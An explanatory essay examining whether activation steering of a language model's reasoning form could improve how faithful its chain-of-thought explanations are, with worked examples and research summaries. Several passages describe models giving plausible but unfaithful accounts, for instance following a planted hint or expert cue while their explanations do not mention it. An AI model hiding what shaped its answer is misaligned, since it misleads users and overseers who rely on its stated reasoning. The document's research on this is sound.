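# Could steering the form of a language model's reasoning improve its explanations?

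## What are steering, reasoning form and a faithful explanation?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out their reasoning before they give an answer, and many people read that text as an explanation of the answer. Steering changes how a model behaves by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, and researchers have begun to apply it to the reasoning itself. In *Compliance versus Sensibility*, Tan, Valentino and colleagues (2026) steered models toward whichever kind of inference an instruction asked for, such as applying a general rule to a case, and suggested that such control could help make reasoning more faithful. Whether it does is still an open question, and much of the difficulty is that both researchers and ordinary readers use a few key terms loosely.

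### How a model writes, and what a chain of thought is

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the end of the text. Then, as *ChainPrune* (2026) sets out formally, the model computes a new distribution from the prompt and everything written so far. After "The museum was", the tokens "closed" and "open" might each get a sizeable probability and "edible" almost none. A reader cannot tell from the finished sentence how the model computed it, even though it reads as if someone had planned it from the start. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says that the model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, and that its own developers do not understand how models do most of what they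 do.

A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to produce one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered correctly.

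Wei and colleagues also investigated why writing out reasoning steps before the answer improved accuracy. When they had a model replace the steps with a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, its accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. The same happened when the model gave its answer first and its steps afterwards.

Models no longer need such examples, because developers now routinely train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought. Many of these models separate the reasoning from the answer with special tags, and *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) takes this format as its starting point. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the chain of thought and show users what seems to be a summary of it. A model can also write an explanation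 after it has answered. Unlike the chain of thought, neither a summary nor a later explanation could have influenced the answer.

People read chains of thought as explanations for several reasons, some better than others. One is how they sound. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from a Canadian AI institute, compares them to what a tutor might say to a student. Another is the word "reasoning" itself. Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is really "reasoning", but *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the word appears in their title without the scare quotes. They also called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", though they added in the same sentence that a full account of the computation remained an open question.

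The idea that a chain of thought shows how a model thinks has spread more widely than the warning that it may not. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among these 1,000 papers, 16 of the 42 on medical AI did so, as did 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems. In *ReTrace*, Felder and Miller (2025) built a tool for visualising traces because they found them long and hard to follow, but they still started from the view that traces give insight into how models think.

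A better reason than any of these comes from how the models work. Nearly all leading models pass each token through a fixed stack of processing layers, which limits how many steps they can compute in a row before producing a token. A later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only through a written token that the model then takes in as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long calculation must pass through the text, which the model uses as working memory. On a hard problem, then, the chain of thought helps to produce the answer. Korbak and colleagues caution that other relevant reasoning may never appear in it, and on an easy question the model may not need the text at all.

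### The form of reasoning

The form of a piece of reasoning is the pattern by which it moves from premises to conclusion, as distinct from what it is about. Suppose somebody asks a model whether the city museum was open on Monday, and the model concludes that it was closed. It could have got there by any of these routes:

- Deduction applies a general rule to a case. The museum closes on public holidays; Monday was a public holiday; so the museum was closed.
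- Induction infers a rule from cases. The museum closed on each of the last six public holidays, so it probably closes on all of them. Monday was a public holiday, so the museum was probably closed.
- Abduction chooses the hypothesis that best explains an observation. The museum's car park stood empty on Monday, though it is usually full. A closed museum would explain that better than anything else that comes to mind, so the museum was probably closed.

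These match the definitions given to the models by Tan and colleagues, who also describe abduction as inference to the best explanation. Only the deduction guarantees its conclusion, and only if its premises are true. The other two conclusions could be false, since the museum might have made an exception for the seventh holiday, and the car park might have been empty because the council had dug up the road.

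The form and content of an argument are distinct, but changing one often changes the other. The three museum arguments reach the same conclusion from different premises: the first uses a rule, the second a record of past closures, and the third a car park. A model that switches from deduction to abduction needs something to explain, and a question that supplies only a rule and a date may not provide it.

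Form is also distinct from vocabulary, so a reader who judges form by phrasing can get it wrong. Tan and colleagues instructed Llama 3.3 70B to reason abductively about whether Missoula is in Montana, given a list of premises. The model wrote that it was looking for the "most probable and simplest hypothesis", but it then deduced the answer from a premise stating that Montana includes Missoula.

Researchers also use "form" more loosely, for the layout and recurring patterns of a text. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compares formats that include plain step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a template filled in for the case at hand. A model answering the museum question might first plan to find out whether Monday was a holiday and then look up what the museum does on holidays. It might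 backtrack, starting from the empty car park, noting the roadworks, and turning to the calendar instead. It might use symbols, writing "holiday → closed; holiday; therefore closed". Form also includes length. For one comparison, Wei and colleagues had an annotator rewrite the worked examples more concisely, so that several short sentences about computers in a server room became two.

The looser and stricter senses can vary independently. The symbolic version just given and the one-line argument in ordinary English are both deductions, and a plan can precede any kind of inference. A result about planning is therefore little evidence by itself about deduction, and vice versa.

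### Activations and steering

A language model represents each token of text as a list of numbers and passes these lists through its layers, each of which computes new numbers from the ones it receives. These numbers are called activations, and they change with the prompt. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer computes from its input, and they stay fixed after training.

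Steering a model means changing its activations while it runs. Tan and colleagues did this by collecting pairs of responses, one that followed the instructed form of reasoning and one that didn't, and calculating the average difference between their activations. They then added that difference to the model's activations as it wrote, which shifts the probabilities of the next token. Since each generated token becomes part of the input for later ones, a small change early in a passage can greatly alter the rest.

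Prompting and retraining are more familiar ways to get a model to reason in a given form. Prompting changes the model's input, for example by following the museum question with a request to apply a general rule. Retraining the model on many rule-based arguments changes its weights, so the effect persists in every later conversation, whether or not it is wanted. Steering changes neither the question nor the weights, and a researcher can turn it up, down or off between answers. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which people who use a commercial chatbot through its website don't have.

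Under this definition, an intervention can count as steering even if it doesn't change the model's inference. For example, it might make the model say "the most likely explanation is" more often without changing its inference in the Missoula case.

### Plausible, faithful and useful explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of explanations that many researchers had conflated. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that led to the model's output. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a plausible explanation makes the model's output convincing, even if the output is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Usefulness also matters to anyone who has to act on an answer. An explanation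 is useful if it helps a person do some task, such as catching a mistake.

In the museum example, the model might say the museum was closed on Monday, when it was open, only because the question ended with "I think it was closed". Its chain of thought could still say that the museum closes on public holidays and Monday was one, so it was closed. That explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because the rule and the holiday played no part in the answer. One could find this out by deleting the remark and running the model again, or by changing the stated reasons and seeing whether the answer changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the view that judging faithfulness takes a counterfactual test of this kind, and that asking readers whether an explanation seems right is not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who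 could tell by looking would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

Suppose the model had written that it was going along with the suggestion in the question. That explanation would be faithful but not at all plausible, since it gives no reason to believe that the museum was closed. It would also be useful, because the reader would learn that the model had added nothing to their own guess.

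A faithful text can still be useless. Suppose the model had really worked through three pages of opening records and misread Monday's entry somewhere on the second. The text would show everything that produced the answer, but hardly anyone would find the mistake. Lim and colleagues note more generally that people may be unable to locate an error in a faithful trace. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) says that current traces are optimised for the model's performance and not for the reader's comprehension, which would help explain the problem.

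An unfaithful text can be useful too, because usefulness, unlike faithfulness, depends on the reader and the task. A reader who checks the holiday deduction against a calendar will see that Monday was an ordinary working day and reject the answer. The text helps that reader even though it is wrong about where the answer came from, but it harms a reader who has no calendar.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more extreme, hypothetical case. A system highlights words in a text to show what supposedly mattered to the model, but it highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would tip them off to wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. So a study in which people do better with an explanation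 is evidence that the explanation is useful, but not that it is faithful. Confusing the two can do harm. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Barez and colleagues define "faithful" more strictly than we do here. They require the steps to be sound reasoning as well as an accurate reflection of how the model decided. Their definition is useful to a doctor or a judge, who wants good reasons as well as true reports. But it would make the admission about following the user's hint unfaithful, because following a hint is a poor way to find out whether a museum was open. A definition that requires only accuracy is better for asking what steering does to explanations, because it lets us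 say that a model reasoned badly and reported its reasoning accurately.

Even in the narrower sense, faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, a critic can nearly always find a case where the explanation differs from the process. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, on a given task or for a given kind of input. A steered chain of thought should be judged the same way, by comparing it with what the model would have written without steering.

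## Why might steering the form of reasoning improve explanations?

Tan and colleagues point out that in ordinary chains of thought, the model usually selects whether to deduce, generalise or look for the best explanation, and nobody can see how. They think this lack of control puts faithfulness at risk. If researchers could steer a model to reason in the form its output names, mismatches like the one in the Missoula case would disappear.

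Steering raised compliance, the share of responses whose reasoning had the instructed form, by up to 29%. Tan and colleagues conclude that intervening on activations can separate a pattern of reasoning from the problem at hand, "offering a path toward improved controllability, faithfulness, and generalizability". Their experiments support the claim about controllability. They measured compliance, accuracy and the model's confidence in its answers, but did not test whether the steered text described what had produced the answer or helped anyone understand it. It is therefore a conjecture that more control would improve explanations, and it could do so in two different ways.

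### The interpretability version

If a researcher added a known vector to a model's activations and its reasoning switched from one form to another, the researcher could learn something about how the model represents that form. An ordinary trace doesn't provide this evidence, because the researcher hasn't changed anything inside the model to produce it.

Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried something close to this. For deductive, inductive and abductive problems separately, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's activations to distinguish its successes from its failures. The probes gave them three vectors, which pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and adding each one improved performance on its own kind of problem. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, accuracy on deductive problems rose from 49% to 55%.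 Wang and Lei call this a "controllable and analyzable handle" on reasoning. However, their vectors distinguish good reasoning from bad within each kind of problem, rather than one form of reasoning from another, so they may improve reasoning more generally. All three also improved accuracy on a set of maths problems by similar amounts.

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, go further and apply logical rules to the activations themselves. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. When the features for "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are active, the software applies a user-written rule to infer "Golden Gate Bridge", and can then steer the model with that conclusion. Anyone can read the rules and see which ones applied, so Helff and colleagues describe the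 method as a path to more auditable AI. But only the added logic can be audited this way, because nobody can simply read how the network computes the features or turns the result into text.

A vector that works is also weaker evidence about a model's mechanism than it looks. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that different vectors can steer a model in the same way. If h is the list of activations at some layer, v the steering vector and α its strength, the next layer receives h + αv. For small α, this changes the scores of the possible next tokens by roughly αJv, where J is a matrix of how strongly each score responds to each activation. If Jw = 0 for some other vector w, then v + w has roughly the same effect on the scores as v. We can't tell from behaviour alone which of these vectors, if any, the model itself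 uses. In one experiment, two methods produced vectors for sentiment that pointed more than 120 degrees apart but had similar effects, though this could also happen if neither vector did much.

A vector fitted to meaningless labels can also change a model's explanations. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, told them that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and asked them to explain their answers. In one model, intervening on a direction that encoded the expert's choice shifted what the model was likely to write in its explanation. A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Studies that claim to have found a vector for deduction should therefore run the same control.

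The interpretability version also includes a more modest claim, that traces are easier to compare when they share a form. Suppose a model answers a hundred questions about opening hours, each time giving a rule, a date and a conclusion. A reviewer can line up the rules and notice that two conflict. This is much harder if some answers cite rules, some cite past closures and some cite car parks. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) describes a further advantage of deduction, which is that a checker can test whether each step follows from earlier statements. With an inductive or abductive step, the checker has to judge how strong the support is. But even a perfect deduction may start from a rule that played no part in producing the model's answer.

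### The user version

The user version relies on different readers needing different forms of reasoning, and nobody has to learn anything about the model's internals. An auditor reviewing expense claims wants reasoning from a rule she can look up, such as "the policy caps hotels at £150 a night, this one cost £180, so the company should refuse the claim." A doctor working out why a patient has a fever may prefer competing hypotheses, with the evidence for and against each, because she might know something that rules one out. A provider could steer the same model toward deduction for the auditor and abduction for the doctor. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes steering toward planning, backtracking and "what if" hypotheses, so the idea also extends to form in the looser sense.

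These pairings of readers and forms are only intuitions. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that people may find deduction more natural than abduction when they reason from effects to causes, as in medical diagnosis.

How faithful the user version must be depends on what the reader wants to know. If the auditor is only deciding whether to pay this claim, she can check the policy and the bill herself, so it hardly matters whether the model did. But if she is certifying that the system follows the policy, she needs to know whether the model used the policy in reaching its decision, because she can't infer anything about the next decision from a correct citation that played no part in this one.

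### Five conditions

Both versions rely on a chain of five steps: someone steers the model, its reasoning takes the chosen form, the text reports that reasoning, a reader uses the text, and the result is better than a method that takes fewer resources would have given. Each step gives a condition, and the expense auditor's case shows what goes wrong if only that condition fails.

1. Steering must set the form. If it doesn't, the auditor gets the same mixture of rules, precedents and guesses as before. The explanations may still be honest and helpful, but not because of the steering. This failure is a real possibility, because steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats predicting which ones from a description as a long-term aspiration.

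2. Steering must change the inference and not only its wording. Suppose that the vector merely makes "therefore" and "it follows" more likely. The model writes that this claim resembles four that the company refused last month, and that it therefore follows that the company should refuse this one too. That may be an honest report, and a scorer who goes by phrasing would count it as deductive, but it gives the auditor no rule to look up. Wang and Lei found that their deductive vectors favoured words such as "therefore", and their abductive ones phrases such as "more plausible". They read this as a sign that the vectors capture reasoning, but vectors that captured only style would do the same. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that a standard method had picked out as related to reasoning. Depending on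 the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of them became active when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning. None of the features they went on to examine met their criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. They studied individual features, so the result is a warning about steering vectors and not a refutation of them.

3. The text must report what produced the answer. Suppose that the model works through the cap and the bill correctly, but refuses the claim because a note in the file calls the employee careless. It would have found a reason to refuse a £120 bill too. The argument is valid and has the right form, but it is a false account of the decision. In three models that Eftekharizadeh tested, the sentence about the expert made the wrong option it named 64 to 68 percentage points more common as an answer. Yet in three of the four models in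 the study, the explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The models wrote these explanations after answering, so they are not chains of thought. But the case shows how easily an influence can go unmentioned, and nothing about the deductive form requires a model to mention it.

4. The text must help people judge answers. Suppose that the model does exactly what it says, but misreads the cap as £105 and refuses a bill for £140. If a tidy deduction makes the auditor less inclined to open the policy than a rambling answer would, she will miss more mistakes, even though the explanation is faithful. The interpretability version could survive this if researchers or software did the checking. The user version could not.

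5. Steering must beat a prompt or a rewrite, at an acceptable cost in accuracy. If the auditor gets an equally good explanation by adding "cite the rule you are applying" to her question, there is no reason to intervene in the model's internals. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one reason to think that steering might still be worthwhile, which is that many reasoning behaviours resist control by prompting. But better explanations of worse answers would be a poor bargain, and in some of Tan and colleagues' tests accuracy fell as they steered more strongly.

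Tan and colleagues' experiments bear on the first two conditions and on accuracy. The third and fourth need other evidence.

### Does the text explain the right answer?

Even if all five conditions hold, one could object that steering changes the computation being explained, so the text explains the steered answer rather than the one the model would otherwise have given. Suppose the user thinks the museum was closed, and this leads an unsteered model to say that it was. When steered toward deduction, the model gives the same answer by consulting the rule and the calendar. Its explanation is true of the steered run but would be false as an account of why the unsteered model gave that answer.

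This does no harm if people receive the steered answer, because that is the answer they need explained. It matters if a company normally runs its model unsteered and steers it only when a regulator asks for reasons. It also matters to anyone who studies steered runs to learn how the model normally reasons, which is much of the purpose of the interpretability version.

Nguyen and Cox (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models to acknowledge cues, which are hints planted in a prompt. This worked reliably in only one of three models. They also considered whether steering might make the cue more salient, so that the model relied on it more. If so, steering would make explanations more honest about the model's reliance on cues while worsening that reliance.

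Steering may also put a model into internal states it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a related method that copies individual activations from one run into another. Suppose a model's natural states all lie within a circle of radius r around zero. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from the centre. They also found unnatural states in real models, including with a method based on average differences between activations, which is how Tan and colleagues built their vectors.

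Such a departure is harmless if the later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it produces the expected behaviour by activating pathways that the model does not normally use. They stress that the harm depends on what one is claiming. The pathway matters to someone who claims to have found how the model deduces things, but not to someone who only wants a deductive argument to check.

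It can be hard to tell when an intervention has succeeded through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which interventions succeeded by using them. Measuring how far an intervention moved the activations from natural ones did little to identify these cases. On a task about gendered pronouns, two such measures did worse than chance, because the interventions that used hidden pathways tended to stay closer to natural activations. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of an abnormal mechanism. The figure was about 30% for one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only with a search method that the researchers had deliberately kept away from the model's usual route, so it is not an estimate for ordinary steering.

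*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers some reassurance, reporting that steered activations in Gemma 3 stayed within the range of variation between normal runs. Given Liu and Chen's results, that alone doesn't show that the mechanism was normal. The paper's stronger evidence is that interventions at two neighbouring positions in the text moved the activations about equally far but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption can't explain the result. Researchers who steer the form of reasoning could run both checks. They should also leave the steering on when they test faithfulness, or they will be comparing steered text with an unsteered run.

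### Can form be separated from content?

Steering for form assumes that a pattern of reasoning exists apart from its subject. The philosopher of science John Norton denies this for induction in *A Material Theory of Induction*. He argues that there are no universal schemas for inductive inference and that each inference is justified by facts about a particular domain, so "all inductive inference is local". If a museum closed on the last six holidays, that is good evidence that it will close on the next one, because museums set their hours by policy. Rain on the last six holidays is poor evidence of rain on the next, although the argument looks the same. If Norton is right, a steering vector could give a model's text the outline of an induction, but whether the induction was any good would depend on facts about its subject.

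Deduction seems easier to separate, since a deductive argument's validity depends only on its form. Yet models often confuse valid arguments with believable ones. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) asked models to judge syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). Without a chain of thought, Qwen2.5-32B recognised all the valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false ones, such as "some dogs are cats". The model's vector for "valid" was similar to its vector for "true", and steering with either vector changed its judgements about the other property.

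But in the same experiments, Bertolazzi and colleagues then built vectors that separated validity from truth, which made the models' judgements more accurate. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) likewise raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on such judgements from 58% to 74%, and made the judgements depend much less on content. When the prompt contained no worked examples, a fixed vector didn't help two of their eight models. Adjusting the steering to each argument reduced this reliance on content in models that hadn't responded to the fixed vector, and raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

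However, these models only had to say whether a finished argument was valid. Writing an argument in a chosen form also requires suitable premises. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a way to remove question-specific content from a vector, but that can't add a missing premise to the question. For example, a model asked what number comes after 2, 6 and 18 can't deduce the answer until it has inferred a rule from the numbers, which is induction.

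Tan and colleagues' accuracy figures are consistent with this. On a set of deductive logic problems, models were typically 20 to 40 percentage points more accurate when they reasoned deductively than when they followed an instruction to reason in another way. The gap was smaller on fact-checking questions, where some models were less accurate when they reasoned deductively. Tan and colleagues sorted the responses by the form of reasoning each model actually used, so some of the gap on the logic problems may reflect differences between the questions in each group.

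The argument therefore still holds, but for fewer problems. Where a problem suits only one form, steering the model toward another will probably reduce accuracy. Steering toward the suitable form may add little, because models usually chose that form even when Tan and colleagues told them to use a different one. Steering helps most when a problem allows several forms and the reader wants one that the model would not have chosen. For example, an editor checking a politician's claim might want the official record that contradicts it, when the model would have argued only that the claim was unlikely.

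## How is the form of reasoning steered inside a model?

Most methods for steering reasoning adapt a technique that researchers first used on broader habits, such as flattering the user or refusing requests. The technique gets its name from *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023). Tan and colleagues used the same basic idea for deduction, induction and abduction. Many newer methods change only one or two of the technique's steps.

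### Contrastive activation addition, step by step

1. Collect pairs of texts, one with the wanted property and one without it. For the museum question, one response might apply the rule about public holidays, while the other argues from the empty car park.
2. Run the model over both texts, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the second list of numbers from the first.
3. Average these differences over all the pairs. The result is the steering vector, v.
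4. While the model writes a new response, add v to its activations at that layer, multiplied by a strength α. If h is the original list of activations, the next layer receives h' = h + αv. Panickssery and colleagues did this at every token after the user's prompt.

Real activations have thousands of numbers per token, but this example uses two. Suppose the activations average (2.0, 1.0) for the deductive responses and (1.0, 1.5) for the others. Then v = (2.0 − 1.0, 1.0 − 1.5) = (1.0, −0.5). With α = 2, the state (0.5, 2.0) becomes (0.5 + 2.0, 2.0 − 1.0) = (2.5, 1.0). With α = −2, it becomes (−1.5, 3.0), which moves the model away from deduction.

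We can measure how far a state lies in the direction of v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The deductive average scores 1.5, the original state scores −0.5 and the steered state scores 2.0, so α = 2 overshoots. A strength of 1.6 would have matched the average's score. But steering at 1.6 would also push a state that already scored 1.5 up to 3.5, because it adds the same vector whatever the starting state.

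The subtraction is useful because it cancels whatever the two texts share. In Panickssery and colleagues' pairs, both texts contained the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and differed only in whether the letter A or B followed. Researchers can't match two pieces of reasoning so closely. The deduction about the museum and the argument from its car park differ in premises and vocabulary, and probably in length. Any difference that recurs across the pairs ends up in v, so if the deductive responses are usually shorter, adding v may shorten the text too.

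### Choosing the layer and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues tried steering at every layer. Layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the 13-billion-parameter version. Middle layers are a common choice. Activations in the first layers can still mostly reflect the token the model has just read, and vectors from the last layers may do little more than favour particular words.

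Steering strength has no standard unit, so the same α in two papers can mean very different interventions. Panickssery and colleagues multiplied the raw average difference by α. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) steered reasoning models to check their work less and scaled the vector to the length of the current activations, so α = 1 adds a vector as long as the activation vector itself.

Steering too strongly damages the text. In the example above, α = 10 would move the state to (10.5, −3.0), far from both averages and unlike any input the later layers received in training. Panickssery and colleagues found that large strengths made the writing worse, according to both GPT-4 and human readers. At the strength that had worked well on easier problems, Vitenko's smallest model switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition maths problems. For a model with 235 billion parameters, Vitenko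 settled on α = 1.5. At α = 2, the model ran into the length limit in 39% of attempts, which Vitenko attributes to loops. Researchers usually choose the strength by trying several values on practice questions, but a strength that suits those questions may be too high for others.

### Backtracking, doubt and examples

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the habits of reasoning models, which are form in the looser sense. They read 100 chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o, and identified six kinds of step. They then gave 100 tasks to five R1-Distill models (smaller models trained to imitate R1) and five ordinary models, and used GPT-4o to label the sentences in the responses by kind of step.

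| Kind of step | Share of sentences, R1-Distill models | Share of sentences, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Restating the task | 7% | 9% |
| Deduction | 52% | 57% |
| Adding outside knowledge | 15% | 24% |
| Testing an example | 6% | 5% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 9% | 2% |
| Backtracking | 4% | 1% |

The R1-Distill models also wrote about twice as much, with 27.6 sentences per response against 14.4 for the ordinary models. At these lengths, the R1-Distill models produced roughly one backtracking sentence per response, compared with about one in every seven responses for the ordinary models.

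Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, including mathematical logic, spatial reasoning and lateral thinking. Three R1-Distill models, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, worked through tasks of this kind, and GPT-4o labelled passages of their output by behaviour. The researchers computed a steering vector for each behaviour without using matched pairs. They averaged the activations over the labelled passages, including the token just before each passage, and subtracted the average over the whole dataset. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector there would change the model's next-token probabilities. They chose layer 12 for every behaviour in the 8-billion-parameter model and layers 24 to 29 in the 14-billion-parameter model.

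Venhoff and colleagues then tested the vectors on 50 new tasks. Adding the vector for backtracking, uncertainty or testing examples made that behaviour more common, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer. They show the sizes of these effects only in a bar chart, but Vitenko's comparisons give some idea of the scale. Vitenko used a direction made in much the same way, from the difference between states just before a paragraph starting with "Wait" and states before an ordinary paragraph. This removed 67% of the paragraphs that opened with doubt on easy school maths problems, and 77% on a harder set.

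A fourth vector made the models add more outside knowledge. Asked for the chance of drawing exactly two hearts in three cards, the unsteered model stated that a deck has 52 cards and 13 hearts, then started calculating. The steered model used the same method but first listed the four suits, the 13 cards in each and the 39 cards that aren't hearts.

Venhoff and colleagues didn't steer deduction. They considered the idea "conceptually ill-defined" because they saw deduction as fundamental to any language model. Their deduction label covered any conclusion drawn from the model's current approach, and it fitted more than half of all sentences. Their success with backtracking is therefore little evidence that one could steer a model from abduction to deduction.

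A vector for backtracking might also simply make the word "wait" more likely. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*. Vectors worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. When the researchers converted their vector directly into token scores, it did not noticeably favour "wait" or "but". It also failed to cause backtracking in the Llama base model from which DeepSeek had made the reasoning model. A vector that only made "wait" more likely would probably have worked in both models.

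This is good evidence that a vector can act on something earlier than the choice of words, but there are complications. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking in the steered text by counting "wait" and "hmm", after checking that the count agreed acceptably with human and GPT-4o judgements. Random noise also made "wait" more common, though less than their vector did. In unsteered text, activations often pointed along the vector when no backtracking followed. They suspect the vector is one of several signals that together make the model backtrack.

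### Judging validity apart from content

Valentino and colleagues steered whether a model judges an argument by its form or by how believable it is, which, unlike backtracking, a reader usually can't see in the text. They filled templates with nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings, to make about 16,000 syllogisms in which validity and plausibility varied independently. One example is absurd but valid, assuming, as traditional logic does, that apples exist: all apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions. Another is invalid even though every statement in it is true: all apples are edible fruits, all apples are fruits, so all edible fruits are fruits.

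Their vector was the average difference between activations on arguments the model judged correctly and on arguments where the content had misled it. They added it at the last token of the argument, just before the verdict, about three quarters of the way through the layers, where probes best separated valid from invalid arguments.

Steering Llama 3.2 1B raised its accuracy and lowered Valentino and colleagues' measure of how far plausibility swayed its verdicts from 44 to 6. But a model can become less biased without becoming better at logic. Gemma 2 9B's bias on the same measure fell from 8.5 to 1.9, while its accuracy fell from 85% to 83%. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama 3.1 8B's bias fell from 20 to 15 and its accuracy from 41% to 31%. Valentino and colleagues chose each steering strength by the ratio of accuracy to bias, so a setting that lowered accuracy could still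 score best if it lowered bias by a larger proportion.

They also found that one sign of α improved a model's accuracy on valid arguments, while the other improved its accuracy on invalid ones. This suggests that the vector partly shifts how likely the model is to answer "valid".

The version of the method that adjusts the steering to each argument uses this. For each new argument, it finds the stored arguments with the most similar activations, checks whether most of them were valid, and sets the sign of α accordingly. In effect, a second classifier predicts validity from the activations, and the steering pushes the model toward that prediction. The classifier helps, which means the activations contained information about validity that the model wasn't using, but this is weaker evidence that the steered model reasons more formally.

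### Aligning worded and symbolic proofs

In *Discovering a Shared Logical Subspace*, Fang, Thai and Lei (2026) looked for what a model's activations have in common when the same proof is given in words and in symbols. For example, "Tweety is a bird, all birds can fly, therefore Tweety can fly" becomes bird(tweety), ∀x (bird(x) → can_fly(x)), can_fly(tweety), where ∀x means "for every x". If some part of the activations tracks the proof in both versions, it might represent the logic rather than the notation.

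They ran each model over the worded and symbolic versions of many proofs and averaged the activations across each version. They then used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method that finds pairs of directions, one in the worded activations and one in the symbolic, along which scores rise and fall together from problem to problem. They kept the worded direction from each of the 32 best-matched pairs. Those 32 directions define the "logical subspace", a small part of the space of possible activations.

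To steer a model, they enlarge whatever part of its current state already lies in that slice. If Ph is that part, |h| the length of the whole state and λ the strength, then

h' = h + λ|h| · Ph/|Ph|.

Suppose the slice were the horizontal axis in the earlier two-dimensional example. The state (0.5, 2.0) has a length of about 2.06, so with λ = 0.1 it becomes about (0.71, 2.0). The state (−0.5, 2.0) becomes about (−0.71, 2.0). The method moves each state further from zero along that axis, whereas a fixed vector would move both in the same direction. It might strengthen a model's logic in general, but it offers no obvious way to choose deduction over abduction.

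Steering raised accuracy by 1.6 to 11 percentage points over an ordinary chain of thought across four sets of logic problems and five models. Random directions gave no consistent gain, and reversing the sign of λ reduced accuracy sharply. Directions learned from one set of artificial proofs also raised accuracy on exam-style questions by 2.6 to 4.4 points.

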